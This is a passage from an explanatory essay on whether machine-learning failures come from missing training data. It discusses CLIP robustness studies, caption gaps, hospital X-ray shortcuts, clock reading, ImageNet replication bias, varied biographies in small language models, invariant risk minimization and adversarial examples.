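The doctors in the fever example could cure the failure because we knew what their records lacked. With real failures we don't have that information, but adding data has worked so often in AI that many people now try it first. Alexei Efros, a leading researcher in computer vision, thinks his field was slow to notice how much of its progress came from data. Mihai's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports a lecture in which Efros called data the "unsung hero" of AI. He compared AI to stone soup, the folk tale in which travellers promise villagers a soup made from stones (the algorithms) and the villagers contribute the vegetables (the data).

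Efros's best example is a program that guessed where a photograph was taken. It searched a large collection for the most similar photographs and used their locations, a method called *nearest neighbour*. Google researchers later got better results with a neural network, but they also used more data. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to give the old method the same data, and it then did about as well as the network.

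Nearest neighbour is templating at its simplest. A mango buyer who used it would give each new mango the verdict on the most similar mango already tasted. If $n$ tasted mangoes are scattered evenly at random over the square of colour and softness, the average distance from a new mango to the nearest of them is about

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

That is 0.05 for 100 mangoes and 0.005 for 10,000. If good and bad mangoes occupy separate regions of the square, even this crude rule will eventually be right almost everywhere. The argument that failures come from missing data is strongest here, because with enough coverage hardly any case is really new.

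Coverage takes far more examples when there are more features. With $d$ features, the distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes four times as many mangoes with two features and about a million times as many with twenty. A photograph has thousands of pixels, each of them a feature. Nearest neighbour can work on photographs only because real ones fill a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and because people can choose measures of similarity that ignore most of the differences. Efros said that neural networks can do many things nearest neighbour can't, so his comparison answers the question for only one task.

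### What made CLIP more robust?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made a more systematic comparison possible. It learned from 400 million captioned images, and it classifies a picture by finding the label that fits it best. When researchers collected a new test set in the style of ImageNet, accuracy typically fell by 12 percentage points for models trained on ImageNet and by 6 for CLIP. CLIP differed from the older models in several ways, so nobody knew which difference explained its smaller drop.

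Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five candidates: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the wording of the labels at test time, and the training objective. A model that is better on ImageNet is usually better on other tests too, so they had to allow for this. Let $\beta(a)$ be the accuracy on the new test that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet model with accuracy $a$ on the original. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

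$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f))$$

If ordinary models that score 70 percent on the original test score 58 percent on the new one, a model that scores 70 percent on the original and 64 percent on the new one has an effective robustness of 6 points.

To isolate the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on these photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with the usual labels. The models trained with text were no more robust. The researchers then took 15 million other Flickr images, on which CLIP's method does produce robust models, and trained a model on them using almost no language. It was about as robust as CLIP. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the images lowers accuracy but leaves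 effective robustness unchanged. The wording of the text and the training objective also made little difference, which left the kind of images as the main cause.

This is good evidence that the data mattered, but elimination does not reveal what it was about the images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, proposed an answer: how often each thing appears. They took 4,029 concepts from standard tests, mostly names of objects, and counted the training examples in which both the image and the caption contained each one. Across 34 models that recognise or generate images, performance on a concept followed roughly

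$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples with that concept. So if going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take 100,000. The relation survived when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most like the test images. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though larger models were narrowing the gap.

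Most of this evidence is correlational, and rare things may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, which may be one reason few people label photographs of it correctly. To find out whether the models failed simply because their training data contained too few wormsnakes, researchers have to add more.

### An explanation that could turn out wrong

Anyone can blame missing data after a failure, because a new case always differs in some way from the training cases. If the buyer's rule fails on a mango, we can say the buyer had never tasted a purple one or, if the mango was yellow, one of quite that shade and softness. Since this explanation fits every possible failure, it doesn't help us understand why a particular one happened.

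To test whether missing cases caused the failure, someone has to name them in advance, add them and train again. They must also compare the result with training on an equal amount of other data, since more of almost anything may help. The test should include cases that nobody added. Suppose the buyer adds purple mangoes from one farm. If the rule then works on purple mangoes from other farms, it probably failed before because its training data lacked purple mangoes. If it improves only on fruit from that farm, the buyer can expect to find more failures elsewhere.

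*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and this hurt performance more than removing random or dissimilar ones. The models still did well on drawings and other unusual pictures, which suggested that they could generalise to new styles.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found a flaw in that conclusion. The earlier study had removed near-copies of particular test pictures from the training data, but the models had still seen many other sketches. At least 6.4 percent of the remaining training images, around 11 million, were drawings, paintings or graphics.

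So the researchers tried to remove every drawing and painting from the training images. They sorted 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separated photographs from drawings and paintings. They set the classifiers so that about 98 percent of the images each one selected were of the right kind, and this gave them 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these correctly classified 39.7 percent of test photographs and 17.8 percent of test drawings and paintings. The researchers then replaced 13 million of the photographs with the same number of drawings and paintings and trained again. Accuracy fell slightly to 39.0 percent on photographs and rose to 40.8 percent on drawings and paintings.

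Such evidence is rarely clearer, because the researchers identified what was missing from the training data and added it while keeping the amount of data equal. More photographs would have been a poor substitute. At every size from 4 to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were roughly 0.4 times as accurate on most tests of drawings and paintings as models trained on an ordinary mixture. The models still learned something about drawings from photographs, since 17.8 percent is far above chance. A harder test would be to add paintings to the training data and measure whether accuracy on sketches improves.

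### What nobody writes in a caption

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) have since tried this with much more data in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They compared training on one pass through 100 billion image-text pairs with training on ten passes through 10 billion, which takes the same computing power. The larger dataset did not significantly improve results on the usual benchmarks, which consist mostly of Western pictures. But one model's accuracy at identifying where photographs of household objects came from rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent.

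The smaller dataset was a random tenth of the larger one, so the two had about the same proportions of each kind of example. The larger one was broader only in that it had more examples of rare things. Something that appears once in ten million pairs has about 1,000 examples in the smaller set and 10,000 in the larger. Adding rare cases deliberately can take fewer resources. When the researchers raised the share of each of seven rare languages to 1 percent, results in those languages improved with little loss elsewhere. Preparation can also reduce coverage. A standard filter for removing low-quality pairs left the data less culturally diverse.

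Some gaps do not shrink as a dataset grows, because people everywhere leave out the same things. Someone posting a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used theories of conversation to predict that captions would seldom mention where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happens before and after. They then checked a training collection of two billion captions and estimated that only 0.1 percent described a spatial relation visible in the picture, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2 percent.

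In tests of 32 versions of an open model like CLIP, with different sizes and amounts of training data, larger scale did not improve performance on position or time and helped only slightly with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores. Counting fell most, from 43.4 to 23.3 percent, though the 43.4 may have been inflated because the counting pictures originally came from the comparison model's training data.

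The next step was to ask people for what was missing. Different groups wrote captions for the same 100 photographs, following the instructions behind three existing datasets (COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo) or new ones that requested all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind under each set of instructions:

| Information | New instructions | PixMo | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO |
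|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Time | 44 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Number | 39 | 43 | 38 | 23 |
| Position | 14 | 21 | 17 | 8 |

People could easily write about what was absent, but they rarely did until someone asked. The pictures already showed the positions and numbers, but the data lacked a written record of them, so collecting more pictures with ordinary captions was the wrong remedy.

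Finally, the researchers gave an existing model about 26,000 more training examples. Its score on the counting test rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent when 39 percent of these examples involved counting, but only to 50.7 percent when about 7 percent did. The comparison is fair and the missing data did help, but the model remained far below people, who get practically all of these questions right. A short round of extra training can't show what would happen if the original data included such captions. The best commercial models in the study did much better, with OpenAI's o1 scoring 97.6 percent on position and 64.7 percent on negation. Those models date from 2024, so their scores are little guide to the best models now, and their makers have not published the training data that might explain the scores.

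### How little is enough?

Nobody can say exactly what data a commercial language model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a case is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

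In one experiment, models first read problems of 2 to 20 steps in one setting, but at most a few two-step problems in another. They then practised in both settings by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When the second setting made up none or 0.1 percent of the original data, the models still failed there after practice. When it made up 1 percent, they learned to solve even 20-step problems there, although the original data had included only two-step problems in that setting.

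In another experiment, the models first read problems of up to 10 steps and then practised on problems of 11 to 14. They got better at problems of 15 to 20 steps, which neither stage had included. Practising on problems too far beyond their existing ability did not bring such gains. This counts against the simplest version of the missing-data view, on which the best cases to add are always the ones the model fails on. The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic problems, so the 1 percent threshold may not carry over to large models trained on the web.

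### When the second hospital makes things worse

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that adding training data from a second hospital often does harm, which should not happen if missing cases caused the failure. The researchers trained models on chest X-rays from four hospital datasets to detect nine conditions or combinations of conditions. Each model learned from either one hospital or two, and they tested both kinds on both hospitals, so the extra data came from a place where the model would be tested.

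They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and measured how the model did on its worst group. Adding the second hospital's data made that result worse in 47 of 108 comparisons (43 percent), and in 51 percent when they kept the total number of X-rays the same.

Combining two datasets can make a model worse by creating a pattern that neither contains alone. About 26 percent of the X-rays in one dataset showed oedema, or excess fluid, compared with 1.2 percent in another. Networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from, because scanners and routines leave traces in the image. In the combined data, those traces predict oedema, so a model that relies on them will tend to miss oedema in patients from the hospital where it is rarer. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where performance got worse, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut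 would classify correctly and fell for the others. Discarding X-rays until both hospitals had the same rate of disease often helped, but sometimes reduced performance further.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tried to predict which added data would help. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 hospitals. For one hospital, a simple model trained on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture drawn from all the hospitals left it unchanged.

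They measured similarity by training another program to tell two hospitals' records apart. The worse it did, the more similar the hospitals were. This measure weakly predicted how well a model would transfer from one hospital to another (correlation −0.30). Comparing the patients' age, sex and race, which people might try first, did not predict it significantly. A neural network's performance fell less than the simple model's, and at one hospital even the least similar data improved it slightly. Larger models may therefore handle mixed data better, but each of these hospitals contributed only about 1,500 training patients, so the study can't show how large that advantage is.

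### Clocks with thin hands

Adding data can also fix a model's failures on cases like those added, but not on slightly different ones. Pictures of clocks on the internet very often show ten past ten, and early models that handled images were bad at telling the time. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, gave a version of GPT-4o extra training on artificial clocks showing all sorts of times. The model then read new times on clocks of the same design fairly well. So far, the failure seems to come from missing data.

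A later model, GPT-4.1, could read these clocks without extra training. The researchers then distorted the dial, as in Salvador Dalí's paintings, or made the hands thinner and gave them arrowheads. The average error was under 4 minutes on ordinary clocks, 23 minutes on distorted ones and 62 minutes on clocks with altered hands. After further training on 300 examples of each kind, the average errors fell to 34 seconds, 13 minutes and 48 minutes.

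GPT-4.1's largest errors came from mixing up the hands. It had apparently learned to identify them partly by their thickness, which failed when the thickness changed. Its success on ordinary clocks therefore had not shown that it had learned how clocks work. The researchers expected companies to fix clock reading soon, and GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, so newer models may read all these clocks easily.

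Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains such cases by arguing that neural networks often track real regularities through fragments that are reliable locally, rather than through a few principles that apply everywhere. He calls this "fractured understanding". Missing data could still be part of the cause, since a model that had seen hands of every thickness would have been less likely to rely on thickness. One could test how far variety helps by training one model on five clock designs and another on fifty, then trying both on a design neither has seen. If both failed equally often, adding more designs would look like a poor remedy.

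### Why do people need so few examples?

Someone who has learned to read one clock can usually read Dalí's. Andrew Ng makes the same point about language in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He argues that people can generalise to a wider range of tasks than the leading models after seeing vastly less text, while companies laboriously build new training data for one niche after another. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* compares this to whack-a-mole and concludes that the rarest cases will remain "forever out of our reach". "Forever" seems too strong, given that larger models were already closing the gap on rare concepts in Udandarao's test, but the underlying objection is serious. If a person can manage without the missing cases, their absence does not fully explain why a machine can't, and we also need to know why the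 machine needed them.

So whether data are missing depends partly on the learner, because a learner with a better inductive bias needs data that cover fewer cases. Three hundred examples of clocks with odd hands were too few for GPT-4.1, but most adults would need none.

The usual reply is that people do not start from nothing either, so counting only the clocks they have seen leaves out most of what they learned from. An adult who sees an unfamiliar clock has watched things turn, bend and melt for years, and was probably told as a child that the short hand shows the hour. Ten years of seeing for twelve hours a day comes to more than 40,000 hours. People also inherit brains shaped by evolution.

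Some of the experiments on machines support this and suggest that earlier learning can make up for limited coverage. In the CLIP study, models that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on drawings. In the arithmetic study, 1 percent was enough in the second setting for a model that had already learned to calculate in the first.

The reply is still incomplete, because GPT-4.1 also had plenty of prior learning, including far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The amount of prior learning therefore can't be the only difference. Ng suggests that people may benefit from continuous feedback and from better ways of representing non-text information. People also choose what to look at and handle, which a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot do.

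Holding the data fixed and changing the learner can separate the learner's contribution from the data's. In the comparisons of this kind that Efros and Fang's team looked at, changing the method made little difference, which is why the data seemed to matter so much. But all the methods compared were ways of training machines on pictures, so the comparisons can't rule out a better learner, and people are some evidence that one is possible. For clocks this may hardly matter in practice, since a company can generate a million odd ones cheaply. Fu and colleagues point out that many other problems don't allow this. Nobody can generate a million real patients with a rare disease, so a learner that needed fewer examples would be much more useful there.

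## When does the fault lie in how the data were measured or prepared?

A model's score is a measurement that depends on how somebody chose and labelled the test photographs. When the score falls on new photographs, the cause may therefore lie in how the test was prepared, though people tend to blame the training data. Researchers who rebuilt part of ImageNet by its original procedure saw every model's score drop. Other researchers later traced much of that drop to a single step in the rebuilding.

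### The same recipe, a lower score

ImageNet's makers searched Flickr and other websites for one class at a time, such as "goldfish" or "throne", and kept the pictures that enough paid workers accepted. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates and clicked on the ones that showed that class. The share of workers who click on a picture is its *selection frequency*.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated these steps to make a new test set of 10,000 pictures, ten for each class. They searched Flickr for pictures from about the same years and gave the workers the original instructions. They also put some of the old test pictures into the grids, so that the same workers judged old and new together. Then they matched the two sets by selection frequency. For example, if 40 percent of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between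 0.6 and 0.8, they chose four of the ten new goldfish pictures from that range.

Most models lost 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Chance could explain only about one point. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test pictures for almost a decade, so the models might have become too well adapted to those particular pictures. But in that case the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the others. Across all the models, with accuracy in percent,

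$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

so each point that a model gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues also tried training on part of the new test set, which is what the missing-data explanation would recommend. This could not account for the size of the drop either, though a few thousand pictures are not many beside the million or so that the models had already seen. How they chose the test pictures mattered much more. From the same pool of candidates they made three test sets, and removed any wrong labels by hand:

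| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take any with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten highest | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Accuracy differs by about 14 points between the rules, roughly the range among all the post-AlexNet neural networks tested. Models clearly do worse on pictures that fewer people select. But the old test pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, lower than the matched set's, so the matched set should have been slightly easier.

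### Ten votes for each picture

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was most of the explanation. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured selection frequency was a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select it. Matching kept the errors in these estimates from cancelling out, even though the estimates were as likely to be too high as too low.

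Suppose that every picture is either clear, in which case 90 percent of workers would select it, or doubtful, in which case 50 percent would. Of the old test pictures, 80 percent are clear, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them. Of the fresh candidates from Flickr, only 20 percent are. Now take a picture that 8 out of 10 workers selected. The probability of that score is

$$\binom{10}{8}\,0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.194$$

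for a clear picture and

$$\binom{10}{8}\,0.5^{10} \approx 0.044$$

for a doubtful one. Among old pictures with this score, the share that are clear is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.044} \approx 0.95$$

Among Flickr candidates with the same score, it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.194}{0.2 \times 0.194 + 0.8 \times 0.044} \approx 0.52$$

Replacing each old picture with a new one that has the same score makes the test harder, because nearly half of the replacements are doubtful pictures that happened to get a high score from their ten workers.

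A million more candidates with ten votes each would not help, because the share would still be 52 percent. More votes for each picture would. If 32 out of 40 workers select a Flickr picture, it is clear with probability 0.99. Engstrom and colleagues derived a similar result from a smoother model. In it, part of the new test set has the same selection frequencies as if nobody had filtered the candidates at all, and the size of that part is

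$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

where $n$ is the number of workers per picture, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, this is 29 percent with ten workers and 9 percent with forty. The number of pictures does not appear in the formula.

The researchers then asked 40 workers about each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the old pictures and 80.7 percent for the new ones, so the new test had been harder all along. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers had screened the workers more strictly. Reweighting the new pictures to match the old ones on these better estimates reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still leave some noise, and two statistical methods of correcting for it reduced the drop to 4.6 points and 3.6 points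 (plus or minus 1.5 for the latter). On the lowest estimate, the matching explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70 percent. The 5.7-point estimate depends on the fewest assumptions, and it is still only about half the original drop. The original votes also support this explanation, since using five of them per picture instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

Nobody has fully explained the rest. Some workers click more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The old pictures had also passed two rounds of checking, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. Models may also be somewhat adapted to the old test pictures. The evidence against this was that each point gained on the old pictures corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones, but the correction lowered that figure to 1.01, give or take 0.09.

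The extra votes were in a sense more data, but they were votes on the same pictures, and they helped the testers rather than the models, since nobody retrained a model. The models may still need more training on doubtful pictures, which Recht and colleagues suggested collecting. That suggestion is reasonable given that models do badly on such pictures, but it would have been a strange response to the finding that they lose 12 points on pictures as easy as the old ones, because that finding was mostly wrong.

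Some of the labels were wrong too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' predictions with new labels for the old test pictures, allowing a picture to have several correct labels. It reports that several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Some of the models' recorded mistakes were therefore mistakes by the people who labelled the pictures. Adding more pictures labelled in the old way would not have revealed this.

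Human checking also affects what kinds of images get into a dataset. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images, without anyone filtering the images themselves. The result looked quite unlike ImageNet, though it covered the same classes.

### Who comes first

If the choice of pictures can move scores by 14 points, a score on ImageNet may be weak evidence of performance on anything else. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat such tests as measuring instruments. A score on a sound test set helps predict performance on further cases from the same source, but concluding that image recognition in general has improved requires further assumptions and evidence for them.

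The best evidence is that the order of the models hardly changes. In the rebuilt test, the models that had ranked 21st, 30th and 64th kept those places, and the old winner came third. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet. Six algorithms developed on ImageNet ranked in the same order on ImageNot. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that years of progress came only from fitting one dataset's quirks.

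Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives. Suppose each model has a skill $s$ and all the pictures in a test have the same difficulty $\mu$. The model's accuracy is

$$\Phi(s-\mu)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. At difficulty 0, a model with skill 2 gets 97.7 percent right and one with skill 1 gets 84.1 percent. At difficulty 0.5, they get 93.3 and 69.1 percent. Both do worse, the weaker one loses more, and the order stays the same. Recht and colleagues meant this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. It would fail if one model were better at animals and another at vehicles, because no single number would then describe a model's skill.

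ImageNet seems to show which of two models is better but not how good either one is, much as a thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but has no degrees. That is enough for someone comparing two training methods, but not for a hospital deciding whether a model makes few enough mistakes. A ranking also can't reveal a fault that all the models share. ImageNet's ranking is least reliable among the best models, where people care about it most. *Are we done with ImageNet?* found that scores on the old and new labels were closely related for the weaker half of the models, but less so for the stronger half.

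### Five ways of writing a life

In the rebuilt ImageNet, the problem was in the test. Training data can have a similar problem even when they contain every fact the learner needs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography, with a date and place of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained a small language model from scratch on the biographies, and then on questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they tested it with questions about the other half, for whom it had been trained only on the biographies.

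The results depended heavily on how many versions of each biography the model had read:

| What the model read about each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five biographies in different words but the same order | 41 |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the biographies. Given the preceding text in a biography, it could predict how each fact would begin more than 99 percent of the time. Yet even a model more than five times as large, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, could answer hardly any questions about people in the test half.

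To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the language model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the language model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could predict the employer only 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The language model had apparently learned to associate Meta with a combination of birth date, university and subject rather than with Anya's name, which is all that a question about her contains. After five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared. The results for date of birth also fit this explanation, since it always came straight after the name in the single biographies and the model answered 33 percent of questions about it, far more than for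 most other facts.

This model lacked variety in how the text expressed the facts. That could also be called a shortage of data, since five biographies are five times as many records as one, but the extra biographies contain no new facts. A program that knew nothing about these people could have written them. Finding out more about Anya, such as her hobbies, would not have supplied what the model lacked.

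Varied biographies were not always necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions in with the biographies from the start, the model answered 86.6 percent of questions correctly with only one biography per person. It seems to have learned from the questions which kinds of facts it would have to produce from a name. The type of model also mattered. Models like BERT, which read a text in both directions at once, failed even after training on varied biographies, except on very short facts.

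These experiments used small models and biographies of made-up people. Other researchers have since confirmed the results with a model of 7 billion parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results with 20 million made-up people. On the real web, many pages describe a famous person in different words, so the problem should mainly affect facts that appear only once or twice. Varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one biography, so varied descriptions of famous people may help with these rare facts too.

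### What shuffling removes

Preparation can also hide which patterns will hold in new data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to distinguish green from beige and fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

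Suppose that 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, and 90 percent in another. Comparing the two collections shows that the link between cows and grass varies, while cows have the same shape in both. But researchers usually pool their examples and shuffle them before dividing them into training and test sets. If the two collections are the same size, the pooled data show only that 85 percent of cows are on grass. The makers of MNIST similarly mixed digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and that it destroys the evidence of what stays stable from one writer to the next.

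They make the point precisely with an example that we can adapt to mangoes. Suppose that sunshine $X_1$ makes a mango sweet, and that a stallholder tastes a slice and sets the price $X_2$ according to the sweetness $Y$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$$

The sunshine and the first noise term both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one region and 20 in another. The second noise term has variance 1 in both. If we predict sweetness from sunshine alone, the best multiplier is 1 in each region. If we predict it from the price alone, the best multiplier is

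$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tfrac12}$$

which is 0.952 in the first region and 0.976 in the second. After pooling equal numbers of mangoes from each, the best multiplier for the price is 0.968, and nothing in the shuffled table shows that it ever varied.

Ordinary training will still select the rule based on price, because its average squared error in the first region is 0.95, compared with 10 for the rule based on sunshine. But if the buyer goes to a stall where every mango costs the same, the price can't be used to predict sweetness, while the rule based on sunshine works as well as before.

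To find the stable rule, Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources separate and look for a model that would be the best choice in each one. In the practical version of their method, known as IRM, training minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's output, $R_e$ is its error on source $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero for a source if nobody could reduce the error there by scaling all the outputs slightly up or down. A rule based on the price can't make it zero for both regions at once, because each region needs a different multiplier.

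Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did not perform as well in tests as the argument for it suggested. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, each drawn from several sources. They repeatedly held back one source for testing and trained 45,900 networks in all. Plain training on the pooled images averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, and IRM averaged 66.0 percent. No method beat plain training by more than one point.

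This is a fair test of the method but a weaker test of the argument about shuffling. In six of the seven collections, the pictures looked different from source to source, but the correct label for a given picture probably didn't change. In the seventh, a set of coloured digits, the link between colour and label changed from source to source, as the link between price and sweetness does. When the researchers chose each method's settings using only the training sources, IRM scored 51.8 percent on these digits and plain training scored 52.0. When they chose the settings by checking results on the held-back source, IRM scored 70.2 percent and plain training scored 58.5. So IRM could find a better rule, but the researchers needed data from the new source to tell which settings would find it.

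*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) supports this with a proof that a model can nearly satisfy the method's requirement, and match the stable rule on nearly all of its training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on cases far from that data. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) reports that methods for handling new sources still often fail to beat ordinary training consistently. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of pooling a persistent puzzle, and argues for giving the model the source of each case when it makes a prediction.

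Somebody once had a column naming the source of the data and discarded it, so keeping that column requires no new observations. But as with the unrecorded factor in the fever example, a column helps only if the learner can use it. For cows on beaches, the missing-data view probably gives better practical advice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few of them.

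### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Chest X-rays provide a well-known real example of networks using background clues, like the grass behind a cow. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other, so an X-ray's source was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. The networks identified the source more than 99 percent of the time, perhaps helped by details such as the metal markers technicians use to show left and right. A network trained on X-rays from both systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

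A program could get a respectable score here without looking at anybody's lungs. Suppose each of two hospitals supplies 1,000 X-rays, with 340 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. The program gives every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one. A randomly chosen sick patient comes from the first hospital with probability 340/350, or 0.97, and a randomly chosen healthy one with probability 660/1,650, or 0.4. If we count ties as half, the AUC is

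$$0.97 \times 0.6 + \tfrac12\,(0.97 \times 0.4 + 0.03 \times 0.6) \approx 0.79$$

Within either hospital, the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Adding another million X-rays in the same proportions would not change the score of 0.79. Scoring each hospital separately reveals the program's fault, using X-rays the researchers already have. The hospital's name is worth recording for this check, even though doctors don't need a program to predict it.

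The fault is harder to fix than to find. Compton and colleagues discarded X-rays to equalise the rates of disease across hospitals. This did not always work, but it worked often enough to suggest that more data is not always the remedy. Adding X-rays from many more hospitals might help by making the shortcut less useful, provided that the hospital no longer predicted the disease so well, but somebody would have to choose those X-rays with the shortcut in mind.

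### Lens flares

A hospital's mark on an X-ray is real and helps prediction, but it isn't part of the patient's illness. Cameron Buckner thinks some of the strangest patterns networks use may be similar. Researchers discovered these patterns through *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered to fool a network. In a famous case, a change too slight for people to see made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

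In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues cast doubt on many researchers' initial view that such networks had simply memorised noise in their training pictures. They altered pictures until a network misclassified them, for example by taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. New networks trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs, even though the labels looked wrong to humans. Learning noise would not have helped them classify ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed the patterns responsible for the misclassifications from ordinary training pictures, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate.

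Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that the patterns could be *artefacts*, rather than noise or real features of cats that people can't see. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to predict where the sun is, so it isn't noise. But its shape depends on the lens as well as the sun, and nobody standing there would have seen it. Buckner gives another example from a cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him the jagged blind spot of a migraine. For him the blind spot was a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day, even though it wasn't part of the forest.

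Artefacts can also come from calculation. If we add up smooth waves to imitate a signal that jumps suddenly from −1 to 1, the sum

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \frac{\sin 5x}{5} + \dots\right)$$

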